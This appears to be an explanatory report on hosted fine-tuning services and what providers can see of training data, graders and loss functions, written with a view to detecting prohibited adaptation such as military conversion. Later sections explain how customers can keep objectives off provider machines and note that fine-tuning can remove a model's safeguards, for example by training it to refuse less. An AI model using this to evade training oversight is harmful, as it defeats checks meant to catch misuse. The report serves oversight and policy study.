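# Hosted fine-tuning services: what providers can see of training data and objectives

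## Fine-tuning and the ways to buy it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first goes through pre-training, in which it is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This produces a file of numbers, often billions of them, called the model's weights. Together with an input, the weights determine what text the model is likely to produce. Fine-tuning starts with a pre-trained model, called the base model, and adjusts its weights to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A well-run job preserves most of the model's general ability and costs a small fraction of what pre-training cost.

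Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends examples or instructions, and the provider does the training on its own machines. The provider normally receives much more information than a company renting out bare processors does, so hosted services might be used to detect prohibited adaptation, meaning fine-tuning that a law, an international agreement or the provider's own terms forbid.

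### Three objectives and an adapter

Suppose a public library wants a model to answer emails about late books in two friendly sentences that state the correct fine.

In supervised fine-tuning, the library writes example emails, each with the reply a good librarian would send, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those replies. The objective, the quantity that training increases or reduces, is here agreement with the example replies. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples.

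In preference tuning, the library supplies two replies to the same email and marks the better one. It might prefer a warm reply to a curt one, for example. Training then increases the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the other.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the library supplies emails and a grader, which is a program or model that scores answers. The grader might give one point for the right fine and subtract half a point for a third sentence. The model writes several replies to each email, and the grader scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies that score above a baseline, such as the average score, and less likely to produce the rest. A reply's advantage is its score minus the baseline. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes this process and notes that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve this way, because it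 produces no good answers to reinforce.

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that training changes while the base model's own weights stay fixed. It works with any of these objectives, and the library's version of the model can be stored as a small file recording how it differs from the base model. One grid of weights W might measure 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, less than one percent of the number in W. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that sells fine-tuning, offers only adapters. It says in the documentation for its service, *Tinker*, that it believes they match full fine-tuning for many important uses.

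Each training step raises or lowers log p(y|x), the log-probability of reply y to email x, and the objectives differ mainly in the coefficient on this term. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is positive for every example reply. In preference tuning, it is positive for the preferred reply and negative for the rejected one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it is the advantage.

The difference is much larger for anyone inspecting the job. They can quickly see what the library wants from fifty example replies, but they learn very little from a list of emails without replies, because the preference for short answers and correct fines is in the grader.

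### Open-weight and closed models

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while customers can reach a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* found that more than half of the models commercially available in spring 2025 were open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, adds that users can bypass a released model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it.

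A customer can tune an open-weight model with or without a hosted service, but must use one to tune a closed model, because only the host has the weights. Even a downloaded adapter would be useless without the base model it modifies.

A model can also start closed and later become open. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines named hosted fine-tuning and monitored API access (use through a programming interface that the developer monitors) as possible stages before a release of weights, to give defenders time to prepare. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported on 6 November, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), that customers could already fine-tune the company's next model, Inkling 2 Small, on the company's platform and that the weights would follow the next week. One provider could therefore expect to see all of that model's fine-tuning for only about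 a week.

### Four ways to run a job

In a managed job, the customer uploads a dataset and chooses a base model and a few settings. The provider runs the whole training procedure and gives the customer a name for calling the tuned model. OpenAI's service works this way, but it no longer takes new customers and, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

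With a training API, the customer runs a program on their own computer that directs each training step. The program sends a batch of examples with an instruction to compute how the weights should change, then an instruction to apply the change, and repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Other instructions make the model produce sample answers or save its current state. Thinking Machines sells a training API, and Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, offers one with nearly identical commands. "Hosted fine-tuning" covers both managed jobs and training APIs.

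The customer can instead rent GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, by the hour and install training software on them. In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines listed what this route required before the company released its own product: an infrastructure team, a supply of GPUs, software libraries to set up, and failed runs to debug. The list is a fair description of the work, though the company has an obvious interest in making renting GPUs sound laborious. Finally, an organisation can buy the hardware and involve no provider.

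| Way to run the job | Who supplies the training software | Who holds the training data | Who holds the resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed job | The provider | The provider has a full uploaded copy | The provider; the customer may be able to download a copy if the base model is open-weight |
| Training API | The provider runs the engine; the customer writes the program that directs it | The customer keeps the dataset and sends it in batches | The provider stores them; the customer can usually download a copy |
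| Rented GPUs | The customer | The customer, on the provider's machines | The customer, on the provider's machines until the customer moves them |
| Own hardware | The customer | The customer | The customer |

A fine-tuning job can involve three parties: the model developer, which made the base model; the cloud operator, which runs the machines; and the customer, which wants the tuned model. The word "provider" can blur the difference between the first two. Sometimes the three are separate organisations. According to the software vendor Tessl, businesses can tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, where Anthropic is the developer and Amazon the operator. Amazon fills both roles when a customer tunes one of its own Nova models on Bedrock. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) mentions this option. Thinking Machines hosts models from OpenAI, DeepSeek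 and others, and since July 2026 it has also hosted its own open-weight model, *Inkling* (2026). A developer that rents GPUs to tune its own model is also the customer.

The distinction matters for detection because the party that cares most about how people use a model may see nothing of the fine-tuning job. For example, when a customer tunes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on another company's service, the training data goes to that company and OpenAI has no part in the run.

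### Small conversions and rules about size

Proposals for checking what AI developers do have mostly concentrated on very large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys possible methods for verifying treaties between states. Scher and Thiergart use the amount of computing in pre-training as a stand-in for risk, and they cite the European Union's AI Act and the American Executive Order 14110, since revoked, as policies with the same focus. Under their scheme, inspectors could ignore sites that cannot support a large run, possibly including sites with only a few AI chips. They acknowledge that agreements may one day have to cover post-training, the later stages of training, which include fine-tuning.

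A rule of that kind works if danger grows with the size of the training run. A fine-tuning run can be small and still dangerous, because the customer starts with a model that someone else has already trained to have general abilities. Converting a civilian model to military use is the clearest case, and several teams have published methods for doing it.

For *SALUTE* (2026), Park, In and colleagues worked with staff of Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, and started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model with about eight billion weights. They first continued its pre-training on roughly 107 million tokens (short pieces of text) from American military doctrine and government documents. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, mixed with general examples. Finally, they used preference tuning on data that included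 about 19,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers about defence. Another model had written the rejected answers to be fluent but flawed, for instance by leaving out a condition. All the military source text was public, and the three stages together took about 166 GPU-hours on two or three GPUs.

Park and colleagues report better performance on defence questions and little loss of general ability. But their training data and test came from the same question-writing process, so the gain mainly shows that the model can answer more questions of that type.

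FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for the military software company EdgeRunner AI, make the bolder claim that their small tuned model is on par with GPT-5 on military tests. They tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and compared it with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four tests at three levels of reasoning effort. The tuned model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. Calling this parity is generous, because the other seven comparisons were ties on tests of 142 to 446 questions, with margins of error wide enough to hide a real gap, and the company keeps the tests secret. The large general military test, with 5,000 questions, is firmer evidence. The tuned model won on it at medium and high effort and lost at low effort. A French entry in a 2025 competition, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*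 (2025), reports similar gains in defence knowledge from tuning the much smaller Mistral-7B.

These projects show that a recognisably military adaptation can fit on a handful of processors, so a rule about large training runs would not cover it. The resulting models answer questions about manuals, medicine and procedure, and none of the projects shows that a few days of tuning yields a targeting system. Both Park's team and FitzGerald's ran freely available training software themselves rather than using a hosted service. Some military use involves no adaptation, so inspecting fine-tuning jobs would not find it. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examined what a customer could build on Microsoft's commercial cloud and concluded that the ordinary ability of language models to summarise and generate text already lends itself to many applications.

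### The argument for watching hosted services

If the size of a run reveals so little, an inspector would want to see what the run is for, and hosted services are an obvious place to look. The argument has six premises:

1. The service receives the training data and the objective.
2. Someone at the service can read them, and may do so under its contracts and the law.
3. What that person or an automatic screen reads there reveals prohibited adaptation.
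4. Enough of the relevant adaptation passes through hosted services.
5. Customers whom a service refuses cannot readily go elsewhere.
6. The findings reach someone who can act on them.

Therefore, hosted services are a useful place to detect prohibited adaptation.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, proposed that companies supplying computing power should keep records on their customers, verify what those customers do and enforce rules against them. It also identified the tension between this oversight and customers' confidentiality as a critical difficulty. A hosted fine-tuning provider that receives training examples can learn things that processor-hours do not reveal, which makes oversight easier but the confidentiality problem worse.

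The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 26 percent. In practice they are not independent, and some become less likely to be true as others become more likely. As a service gets better at recognising military training data, customers with such data have more reason to rent GPUs instead. Coverage (the share of fine-tuning that passes through hosted services) will therefore be lower after screening begins than a measurement taken beforehand would suggest.

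How much coverage is enough depends on the rule. A developer enforcing its terms on a closed model needs to see only the fine-tuning jobs run on that model, all of which go through its own service or its licensed hosts. Two governments that had agreed to ban military conversions would also need to know about every capable open-weight model, including copies downloaded before the agreement.

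## What training data a hosted service receives and who can read it

Training software needs the text of both an email and its reply to make a model more or less likely to give that reply. Providers encrypt training data on disk and in transit, but the software has to work on the decrypted text. A library that fine-tunes a model on its emails about overdue books therefore gives the provider a readable copy, whichever service it chooses.

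The second premise, that someone at the service can read the data and may do so, needs more care because people use "can see" to mean four different things. A provider has technical access if one of its employees or programs can open the data. It has contractual permission if its agreement with the customer allows that. Actual practice is whether anyone opens the data, and how often. A provider has a duty to look if leaving the data unread would break a law or a contract. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an engineer might have credentials that open the library's emails, under a contract that allows it only for repairs, at a company where nobody has opened a customer's file all year or is required to.

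### Where the file goes

Managed jobs usually start from a JSONL file, a text file with one training example per line. In January 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a sample line in *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*. It pairs a prompt about consumer complaints with a reply recording one complaint about a store credit card, including the lender's name, a ZIP code and the tag "Servicemember". Anyone who opened a file of such lines would quickly learn what the model was being taught and a good deal about the people described in the file.

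Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training API, takes training examples as a stream of batches rather than as a file. The company still receives every example used in training, along with a loss function, the formula for the objective.

| Service | Where the training data sits | Who holds the encryption keys | Where the tuned weights sit | What remains after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | OpenAI's storage | OpenAI by default | OpenAI's systems | The file and job record until the customer deletes them; abuse logs for up to 30 days |
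| Microsoft Foundry (includes Azure OpenAI) | The customer's Azure account | Microsoft; the customer can add a key | Microsoft's service, for that customer only | The file and model until the customer deletes them; a pass or fail from the safety evaluation |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer's storage bucket | AWS, or the customer with a permit for Bedrock | A bucket that AWS controls | No training data in Bedrock; the customer's own file |
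| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | The customer's storage bucket | Google, or the customer | The customer's Google project, in a region the customer picks | The customer's own file and the tuned model |
| Tinker | Batches sent to Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines' storage; the customer can download open weights | What the company needs to provide the service or comply with the law |

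On Foundry, Bedrock and Google's platform, the file stays in the customer's own cloud account, but this is less private than it sounds because the account's storage is on the provider's disks. AWS explains in *Model customization access and security* that the customer has to create a role, a set of permissions that lets Bedrock list and read the contents of the customer's bucket (a storage folder). When the job starts, Bedrock takes on that role, reads the file, trains the model, writes performance figures to the customer's bucket and puts the tuned weights in a bucket of its own. Google's arrangement is similar. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a software account in the customer's project runs the job, and Google's software produces a summary of the dataset that the customer can view afterwards.

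Customer-held encryption keys do not prevent provider access either. On Bedrock, the customer creates a key in Amazon's key-management service and names it when submitting the job. Bedrock then obtains a grant, a standing permission to use the key, and uses it to encrypt and decrypt the tuned weights. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the grant lasts as long as the model does unless the customer revokes it, after which Bedrock can no longer decrypt the model. Revoking the grant protects the model well against a thief or a careless employee, and equally well against an investigator who later asks AWS for it.

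Microsoft keeps its own layer of encryption on stored data even when the customer adds a key. OpenAI offers customers some control over encryption keys through Enterprise Key Management, which it describes in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

How long a provider keeps training data matters more for oversight than whether the data is encrypted. OpenAI keeps training files and job records until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can turn on "zero data retention" for many parts of its API, but not for file storage or fine-tuning, so OpenAI always holds fine-tuning data for some time. AWS says Bedrock keeps no training data after the job finishes.

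In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft says that it evaluates tuned models in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. This promise covers the evaluation but not the uploaded training file, which remains in the customer's Azure account until the customer deletes it. Microsoft also tells the customer which categories of harm caused a failure, so a customer who saves that message has a fuller record of the failure than Microsoft's log.

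Suppose a customer trains a model on 1 March and deletes the file and the model on 2 March. By mid-April, OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs would have expired, though OpenAI can keep them longer for legal or safety reasons. Bedrock would hold no training data, and Microsoft's evaluation log would contain a single verdict. On all four managed services, the customer largely decides how long the best evidence is kept.

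If the customer keeps the tuned model, some of the training data may survive in it after the file is deleted. AWS warns that a tuned model can reproduce parts of its training data in its answers, so someone with permission to run the model might recover examples from the deleted file. Those answers are an unreliable record of the data, but the possibility of recovery gives customers a reason to guard the weights as closely as the data.

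### What employees are able to open

Software at each of these services reads the training data. It is harder to establish whether employees can read it, and AWS's statements show how much the answer depends on wording.

In its January 2025 post, AWS said that training data was unavailable to both the Bedrock service team and model providers, its term for the developers of the base models. It also said that Bedrock stores the tuned weights in "the model provider AWS account". According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer has no access to this account, despite its name. AWS keeps one for each developer in each region, and the Bedrock team owns and operates it. A company such as Meta therefore cannot see the training data or the tuned weights when a customer tunes a Llama model on Bedrock. It is less clear whether the Bedrock team can see the data, since it operates the accounts in which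 the training takes place.

AWS makes a stronger promise in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Mantle is its newer inference engine, the software that runs finished models to produce answers, and AWS built it without any means for employees to log in. Under Bedrock's weaker ordinary standard, AWS gives each employee only the access the job requires, for only as long as needed, and logs and audits any access to systems that hold customer data. The logging implies that such access is possible. Because AWS presents Mantle as a system for answering prompts, the Mantle guarantee does not obviously extend to training jobs.

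The other companies also have controls that imply some employees have access. Google Cloud offers Access Transparency, a log of what Google employees do with customers' content. Thinking Machines requires a hardware token from anyone accessing its production systems. At most hosted services, at least a few employees could probably open a training file, and doing so would probably leave a record.

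### What the contracts allow

Thinking Machines Lab, the smallest of the five companies, has the most explicit permission to read training data. Under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), it may monitor any customer content, "including through automated or manual review", to check compliance with the agreement and the law and for other safety purposes. Customer content includes training datasets, so an employee would have a contractual basis for opening a suspicious one.

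However, another clause in the same document limits the company's use of customer content to providing the service and complying with the law. An annex on data protection allows the company to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and it takes precedence over the rest of the contract on that subject. A customer's lawyer could therefore argue that the general right to monitor does not apply to a dataset full of names and addresses.

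The large cloud companies' rules on human review mainly cover prompts and completions, the text a customer sends to a finished model and the text it returns. Microsoft gives the most detailed account. When its automated systems flag a pattern of possible abuse, an authorised employee can retrieve the relevant items by request number from a secured workstation, after a manager has approved temporary access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review, and Microsoft may then rely on automated checks alone. Microsoft also checks training files automatically before a job starts, but its human review procedure does not mention those files.

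Google Cloud may log prompts that its classifiers find suspicious, and authorised employees may review them. Google does not encrypt these logs with the customer's own key. It kept them for up to 30 days according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025), and up to 90 days by August 2026. Customers with a master agreement, a negotiated contract usually signed by large organisations, are exempt by default. Google's data retention guide, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, covers prompts, cached text and search queries but has no entry for tuning datasets.

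It is less clear who can read training data at OpenAI. The company generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use by default, and its retention table lists the same 30-day period for the fine-tuning endpoint as for the endpoints that handle ordinary prompts. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reported that authorised employees and specialised contractors could read API data when investigating abuse. The logs may therefore let reviewers see some training data, though OpenAI mainly describes them as containing prompts, responses and classifier output.

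### Exceptions for named models at AWS

AWS changed its position on human review within a few months. In April 2026, its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system in which no human reviewed or had access to prompts or answers. By October, the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud described "zero operator access" instead and added exceptions for particular models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may review what the classifiers flag.

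These exceptions do not let AWS employees read training data. *Data retention* defines the settings in terms of the prompts and outputs of inference requests, which ask a finished model for answers. It applies them to the three programming interfaces for these requests, and customers start fine-tuning jobs with a different command. The new reviewers may read what people ask Claude Fable 5, but AWS has not given them access to customers' training examples.

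A customer who then uses the tuned model on Bedrock exposes something of its purpose, because AWS said in April that its classifiers might also run on models tuned there. But these checks happen after tuning and cover only use on AWS's own service.

Who can read customers' data can also depend on the cloud, even for the same model. AWS does not share Claude Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, whereas Google requires customers to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring if they want to use the model. Anyone writing a rule about what "the provider" sees would have to specify the company, cloud and model, and revisit the answer every few months.

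### Practice, and the missing duty to look

Published terms are weak evidence of what companies do in practice, since a company may hold a broad right to inspect data and never use it. Customers have some ways to check. Customers whom Microsoft has exempted from human review can look up a setting to confirm that Microsoft has turned off storage of their prompts for reviewers. AWS customers who use their own encryption keys can log each request Bedrock makes to use those keys. Thinking Machines lets a customer audit its data protection once a year with 30 days' notice.

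All these tools help customers who worry that a provider is looking at their data too much, but they would be of little help to a regulator who worried that a provider was not looking at all. An access log doesn't record an employee's decision not to open a file, and a data protection auditor would count that decision as a success.

None of the five companies promises customers that a person will read training data. Thinking Machines writes that it has the right "but not the obligation" to monitor, and the cloud companies mostly describe what they "may" log or review. The closest thing to a duty is in the AWS exception for Claude Fable 5, where AWS reviews traffic because Anthropic made human review a condition of offering the model. A developer could ask a cloud operator for a similar clause about training files, which would give it some assurance about jobs it cannot inspect itself.

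Legislation could require more providers to screen training data. Thinking Machines' terms already allow it to use customer datasets to comply with applicable law, and the annex on personal data makes the same exception. The company could therefore comply with such a law without changing its contract, although it would normally have to tell customers about the requirement before acting on it.

### One job and the companies behind it

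Suppose a manufacturer uses Tinker to tune a model from the open-weight Qwen series, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, rents computing capacity. In April, Google Cloud (2026) announced an expanded agreement to supply the company with machines built around Nvidia's GB300 chips. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* linked the agreement to Tinker and said the company also uses Google's Spanner database and Google's software for managing groups of machines. Thinking Machines' terms name Google Cloud as one of four subcontractors that may process personal data on its behalf.

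| Company | Part in the job | Training data it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Runs Tinker | Every example it trains on |
| Google Cloud | Supplies the machines | Potentially what is in use on those machines, but it has no stated role in reviewing it |
| OpenAI | Classifies text through its moderation API | Whatever text Thinking Machines submits |
| Cloudflare | Delivers web traffic | Potentially the requests that pass through its servers |
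| WorkOS | Handles logins | None; it handles users' identities |
| Alibaba | Developed the base model | None |

Google may be able to access the decrypted examples, because it controls the machines on which Tinker processes them. But it does not run the training software, and its abuse monitoring covers its own generative AI services, not programs that customers run on rented machines. Google would have to make a deliberate effort to learn what the manufacturer was doing.

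OpenAI may receive some of the manufacturer's text even though it developed neither Tinker nor the base model. Its moderation API takes text and returns a judgement on whether it is harmful. Thinking Machines' terms do not specify whether it submits training examples, prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's retention table lists no storage for this endpoint, so OpenAI could classify a passage as violent without keeping a copy, and any lasting record of the result would have to be at Thinking Machines.

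OpenAI discloses that it relies on Cloudflare to decrypt web traffic for some of its regional addresses. If Thinking Machines routes training requests through Cloudflare in the same way, training examples also pass briefly through Cloudflare's servers in readable form. Thinking Machines has to bind its subcontractors to data-protection obligations at least as strict as its own. These obligations protect the manufacturer, but they also make it unlikely that a subcontractor would look for misuse on its own initiative.

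Alibaba, which wrote the licence for the Qwen model, learns nothing about the job, including its training data. The manufacturer has to follow the licence. Thinking Machines can see the data, but it is not a party to the licence, disclaims responsibility for compliance with it, and has taken on no duty to enforce it. An inspector would have to go to Thinking Machines, because it is the only company in the chain sure to have received both the examples and the tuned weights.

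### The case for keeping the data closed

Customers have good reasons to limit who can read their data. A manufacturer might tune a model on records of failed experiments that would save a competitor years of work, and a trade secret can lose its legal protection unless its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Thinking Machines promises to protect customers' confidential information for five years after the contract ends, and trade secrets indefinitely. If a court or a law compels it to disclose this information, it must warn the customer first where the law permits, which could alert a customer who is under investigation.

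A hospital that uploads patient data for fine-tuning puts at risk patients who did not sign the contract with the provider. If it wants a model to draft discharge letters, it would get the best results from real letters, which contain names, diagnoses and medications. Thinking Machines forbids customers to upload health information at all. OpenAI lets organisations that have signed its healthcare addendum process patient data under two special retention settings, but fine-tuning is ineligible for both. AWS describes Bedrock as aligned with HIPAA, the American law on health information. The hospital therefore has a reason to choose a service whose operator says that its team cannot see the training data.

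Privacy law also discourages providers from reading customers' data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Thinking Machines' terms make the customer the controller and the company the processor. A processor that reads customers' files for its own purposes could become legally responsible for that use as a controller, so lawyers at a hosted service would want a clear legal basis before allowing it.

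The Tinker clause that bars patient records also bars any data whose distribution the law restricts, which would plausibly include export-controlled weapons designs. A customer who obeyed the contract could still use public manuals, as the South Korean paper *SALUTE* did, but would not upload the most revealing military files. Anyone who uploaded those files in breach of the contract would have a strong reason to disguise them.

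The loss of oversight is smaller than it first appears at one stage, the initial check, and larger at another. The initial check has to be automatic because nobody could read every file. At 20 seconds per example, one person would need more than 1,400 hours to read the 255,000 questions and answers in *SALUTE*'s supervised fine-tuning. Software can perform this check without keeping any text.

When no employee may open customer data, the provider can't have a person check a file that software has flagged. A reviewer could read 100 randomly chosen examples in about half an hour. If only one example in twenty concerned weapons, the chance of the sample containing none of them would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. Without that check, the provider has to rely on the classifier or ask the customer for an explanation.

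Microsoft's procedure for flagged prompts would suit flagged training files with little change. A small group of reviewers would read the files under confidentiality, with a manager's approval and a log of what they opened, and no one would read most customers' data. But a provider that introduced this procedure would risk losing customers if its competitors did not, because privacy is one of the things hosted services sell. Fireworks AI, which also offers hosted fine-tuning, invites customers in *Secure Training* to choose among its training products based on how private their data needs to be.

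## Where the training objective is held

A hosted service has to receive the training text in readable form, but it can train the model without receiving the whole objective. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer may keep the grader on its own computer and send the provider only numbers derived from the scores. The first premise of the argument for watching hosted services does not account for this case, because it treats the provider as receiving both the text and the objective.

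Supervised fine-tuning does not allow this separation. Training makes the example replies more probable, so anyone who holds the library's fifty emails and replies also holds the objective. The provider also knows which tokens the model learns from. In Fireworks AI's training API, for example, each token has a weight, 0 in the prompt and 1 in the reply, and the model learns only from tokens weighted 1.

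In a managed preference-tuning job, the provider receives both replies to each email and a label showing which one the library preferred, but not the reason for the preference. A librarian might reject a reply for its tone, its length or a wrong fine, and a single pair usually fits several explanations. A reader could normally work out the main reasons from a few hundred pairs.

If the South Korean defence project *SALUTE* had trained its model on a hosted service, the provider would have received its military documents, example answers and preference pairs. The provider could have learned from these alone what the training rewarded.

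### Where the grader runs

A customer who used OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning put the whole grader in the job request. In OpenAI's worked example, a fictional company called Copernicus trains a model to answer questions about its security. Half the score depends on whether the model's verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review" exactly matches the correct one. A second model marks the explanation from 0 to 1 for the other half. Its instructions contain Copernicus's full security policy, a five-level marking scheme and several marked sample answers. Someone reading this request would learn far more about Copernicus's aims than they would from the list of questions. OpenAI ran the grader itself and reported the average score for each part at every training step.

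This arrangement has probably ended. The only model it supported was o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

Microsoft offers similar graders for OpenAI models on its own cloud. According to Microsoft, the customer can supply a text comparison, a prompt for a grading model, a Python program of up to 256 kilobytes, or a formula that combines several of these. The Python program runs on Microsoft's machines without network access, so everything it needs has to be in the upload or the dataset. Microsoft therefore holds the complete grading rule, but it might not understand it. For example, a program could compare a hash of each answer with a stored hash. Someone reading the code would not know which answer it rewarded until the model produced one that matched.

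Microsoft has also offered a way for customers to keep the rule to themselves. *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a Microsoft guide for customers in a private preview, describes an "endpoint grader", which is a web address on a server the customer chooses. For each answer, Microsoft's training software sends that address the answer and the matching row of the dataset, then waits up to ten minutes for a single number in reply. The server might run a program, search a confidential database or ask a person to produce the number, and Microsoft can't tell from the reply which method it used.

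The same preview lets the model use the customer's own tools during training, such as a search of the customer's records. Private tools keep much less from Microsoft than private graders do, because the tool's output goes to the model, which runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft would therefore receive any record the search returned, but not the rule for judging what the model did with it.

AWS's arrangement falls in between. In SageMaker AI, a broader machine-learning service than Bedrock, customers can write their own reward code. AWS's *RFT evaluation* describes putting the scoring criteria in a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. The software that calls the function needs only the score. But AWS stores the function's code on its own systems, in the customer's account, so an investigator with authority over AWS might be able to obtain it even if the training team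 never sees it.

| Arrangement | Where the grader runs | What the provider receives of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement fine-tuning | OpenAI's machines | The full grader and every score |
| Microsoft, ordinary graders | Microsoft's machines | The full grader and every score |
| Microsoft, endpoint grader | A server the customer chooses | Every score |
| AWS SageMaker AI, Lambda function | The customer's AWS account | Every score; the code is on AWS's systems |
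| Fireworks AI, managed job with an uploaded evaluator | Fireworks AI's machines | The evaluator's code and every score |
| Tinker or Fireworks AI's training API | The customer's computer | A number for each token |

### One training step on Tinker

Tinker gives the provider the least information about the objective, and the reason lies in how its commands divide the work. Suppose the library uses it for reinforcement fine-tuning. Each step has four parts:

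1. The library's program calls `sample`. Thinking Machines' server runs the model and returns several replies to an email, with the log-probability of each token.
2. The program scores the replies on the library's own computer and converts the scores into advantages.
3. The program calls `forward_backward` and sends the replies with their advantages. The server runs the text through the model, then calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, the quantity that training reduces. These figures are the gradients.
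4. The program calls `optim_step`, and the server uses the gradients to update the model.

The grader runs only in part 2. Thinking Machines says the customer's program can run on a computer without a GPU, so running the grader on the customer's own computer costs little unless the grader is a large model.

Everything the server needs for `forward_backward` travels in a package called a datum. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, a datum contains the input tokens and whatever numbers the chosen loss requires, so that the server never has to look anything up elsewhere. For supervised fine-tuning the loss is cross-entropy:

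L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the target token at position t, p(xₜ) is the probability the model assigns it given the preceding text, and wₜ is its weight. Because of the minus sign, reducing the loss means raising the probability of the tokens with positive weights. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* gives the usual weights as 1 for text the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, a common choice is the importance-sampling loss:

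L = −Σ [p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)] Aₜ

Aₜ is the advantage at position t. The model assigned the token probability q when it wrote the reply, and assigns it probability p during training. The two should match if nothing has changed in between. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling* explains that they often differ slightly, partly because the same calculation on GPUs does not always give identical results. The ratio p/q corrects for the difference. If a token had a probability of 0.20 at sampling and 0.22 in training, the ratio is 1.1 and the token counts for ten percent more.

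When p equals q, the advantage in importance sampling has the same effect as the weight in cross-entropy, so in both kinds of training the server processes a list of tokens with a number attached to each. An importance-sampling datum has no field for a description of the grader, or even for the original score, and the server rejects any extra field that a customer adds.

Anyone inspecting the data would have to read the advantages as carefully as the text, because the same harmless text can be used for opposite objectives. For example, two customers could each submit the same thousand polite refusals to dangerous requests, with one giving every refusal a positive advantage to train the model to refuse more often and the other giving them negative advantages to train it to refuse less.

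### A loss function on the customer's computer

Tinker's built-in losses do not cover every method, so another command, `forward_backward_custom`, lets customers write their own loss function. A provider would ordinarily have to receive that function to run it, but Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how to avoid this by splitting the calculation in two.

The server runs the text through the model and returns the log-probability of each target token. The customer's program applies its private loss function, calculates how fast the loss changes as each log-probability changes, and sends these gradients back. The server multiplies each log-probability by its gradient, adds up the results, and trains the model using the sum as a stand-in for the private loss.

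The stand-in gives the correct update because of the chain rule. The model's weights affect the customer's loss only through the log-probabilities. Once the server has the derivative of the loss with respect to each log-probability, it can use the model, which it already has, to compute the gradient with respect to the weights.

Thinking Machines illustrates the command with a loss that adds up the squared log-probabilities. If two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0 (probabilities of about 61 and 14 percent), the customer's loss is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The derivative of a square is twice the original number, so the gradients are −1 and −4.

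Tinkex, an independent version of the Tinker client for the programming language Elixir, sends the server the input, the target tokens and weights equal to minus the gradients. In this example, the server would receive weights of 1 and 4 and apply ordinary cross-entropy, raising the log-probability of both tokens with four times as much weight on the less likely one. The squaring rule stays on the customer's computer, so the server would calculate a loss of 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 2.0 = 8.5, which differs from the customer's loss.

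An engineer at Thinking Machines could still easily recover this particular rule. The server calculated the log-probability of −2.0 and received the weight of 4 that the customer's computer returned for it. If the engineer plotted weight against log-probability for a few hundred tokens, the points would lie on a straight line with a slope of −2, and a sum of squares is the natural loss with that pattern. Running a loss function on the customer's computer does not keep it secret if it depends only on numbers the server also has.

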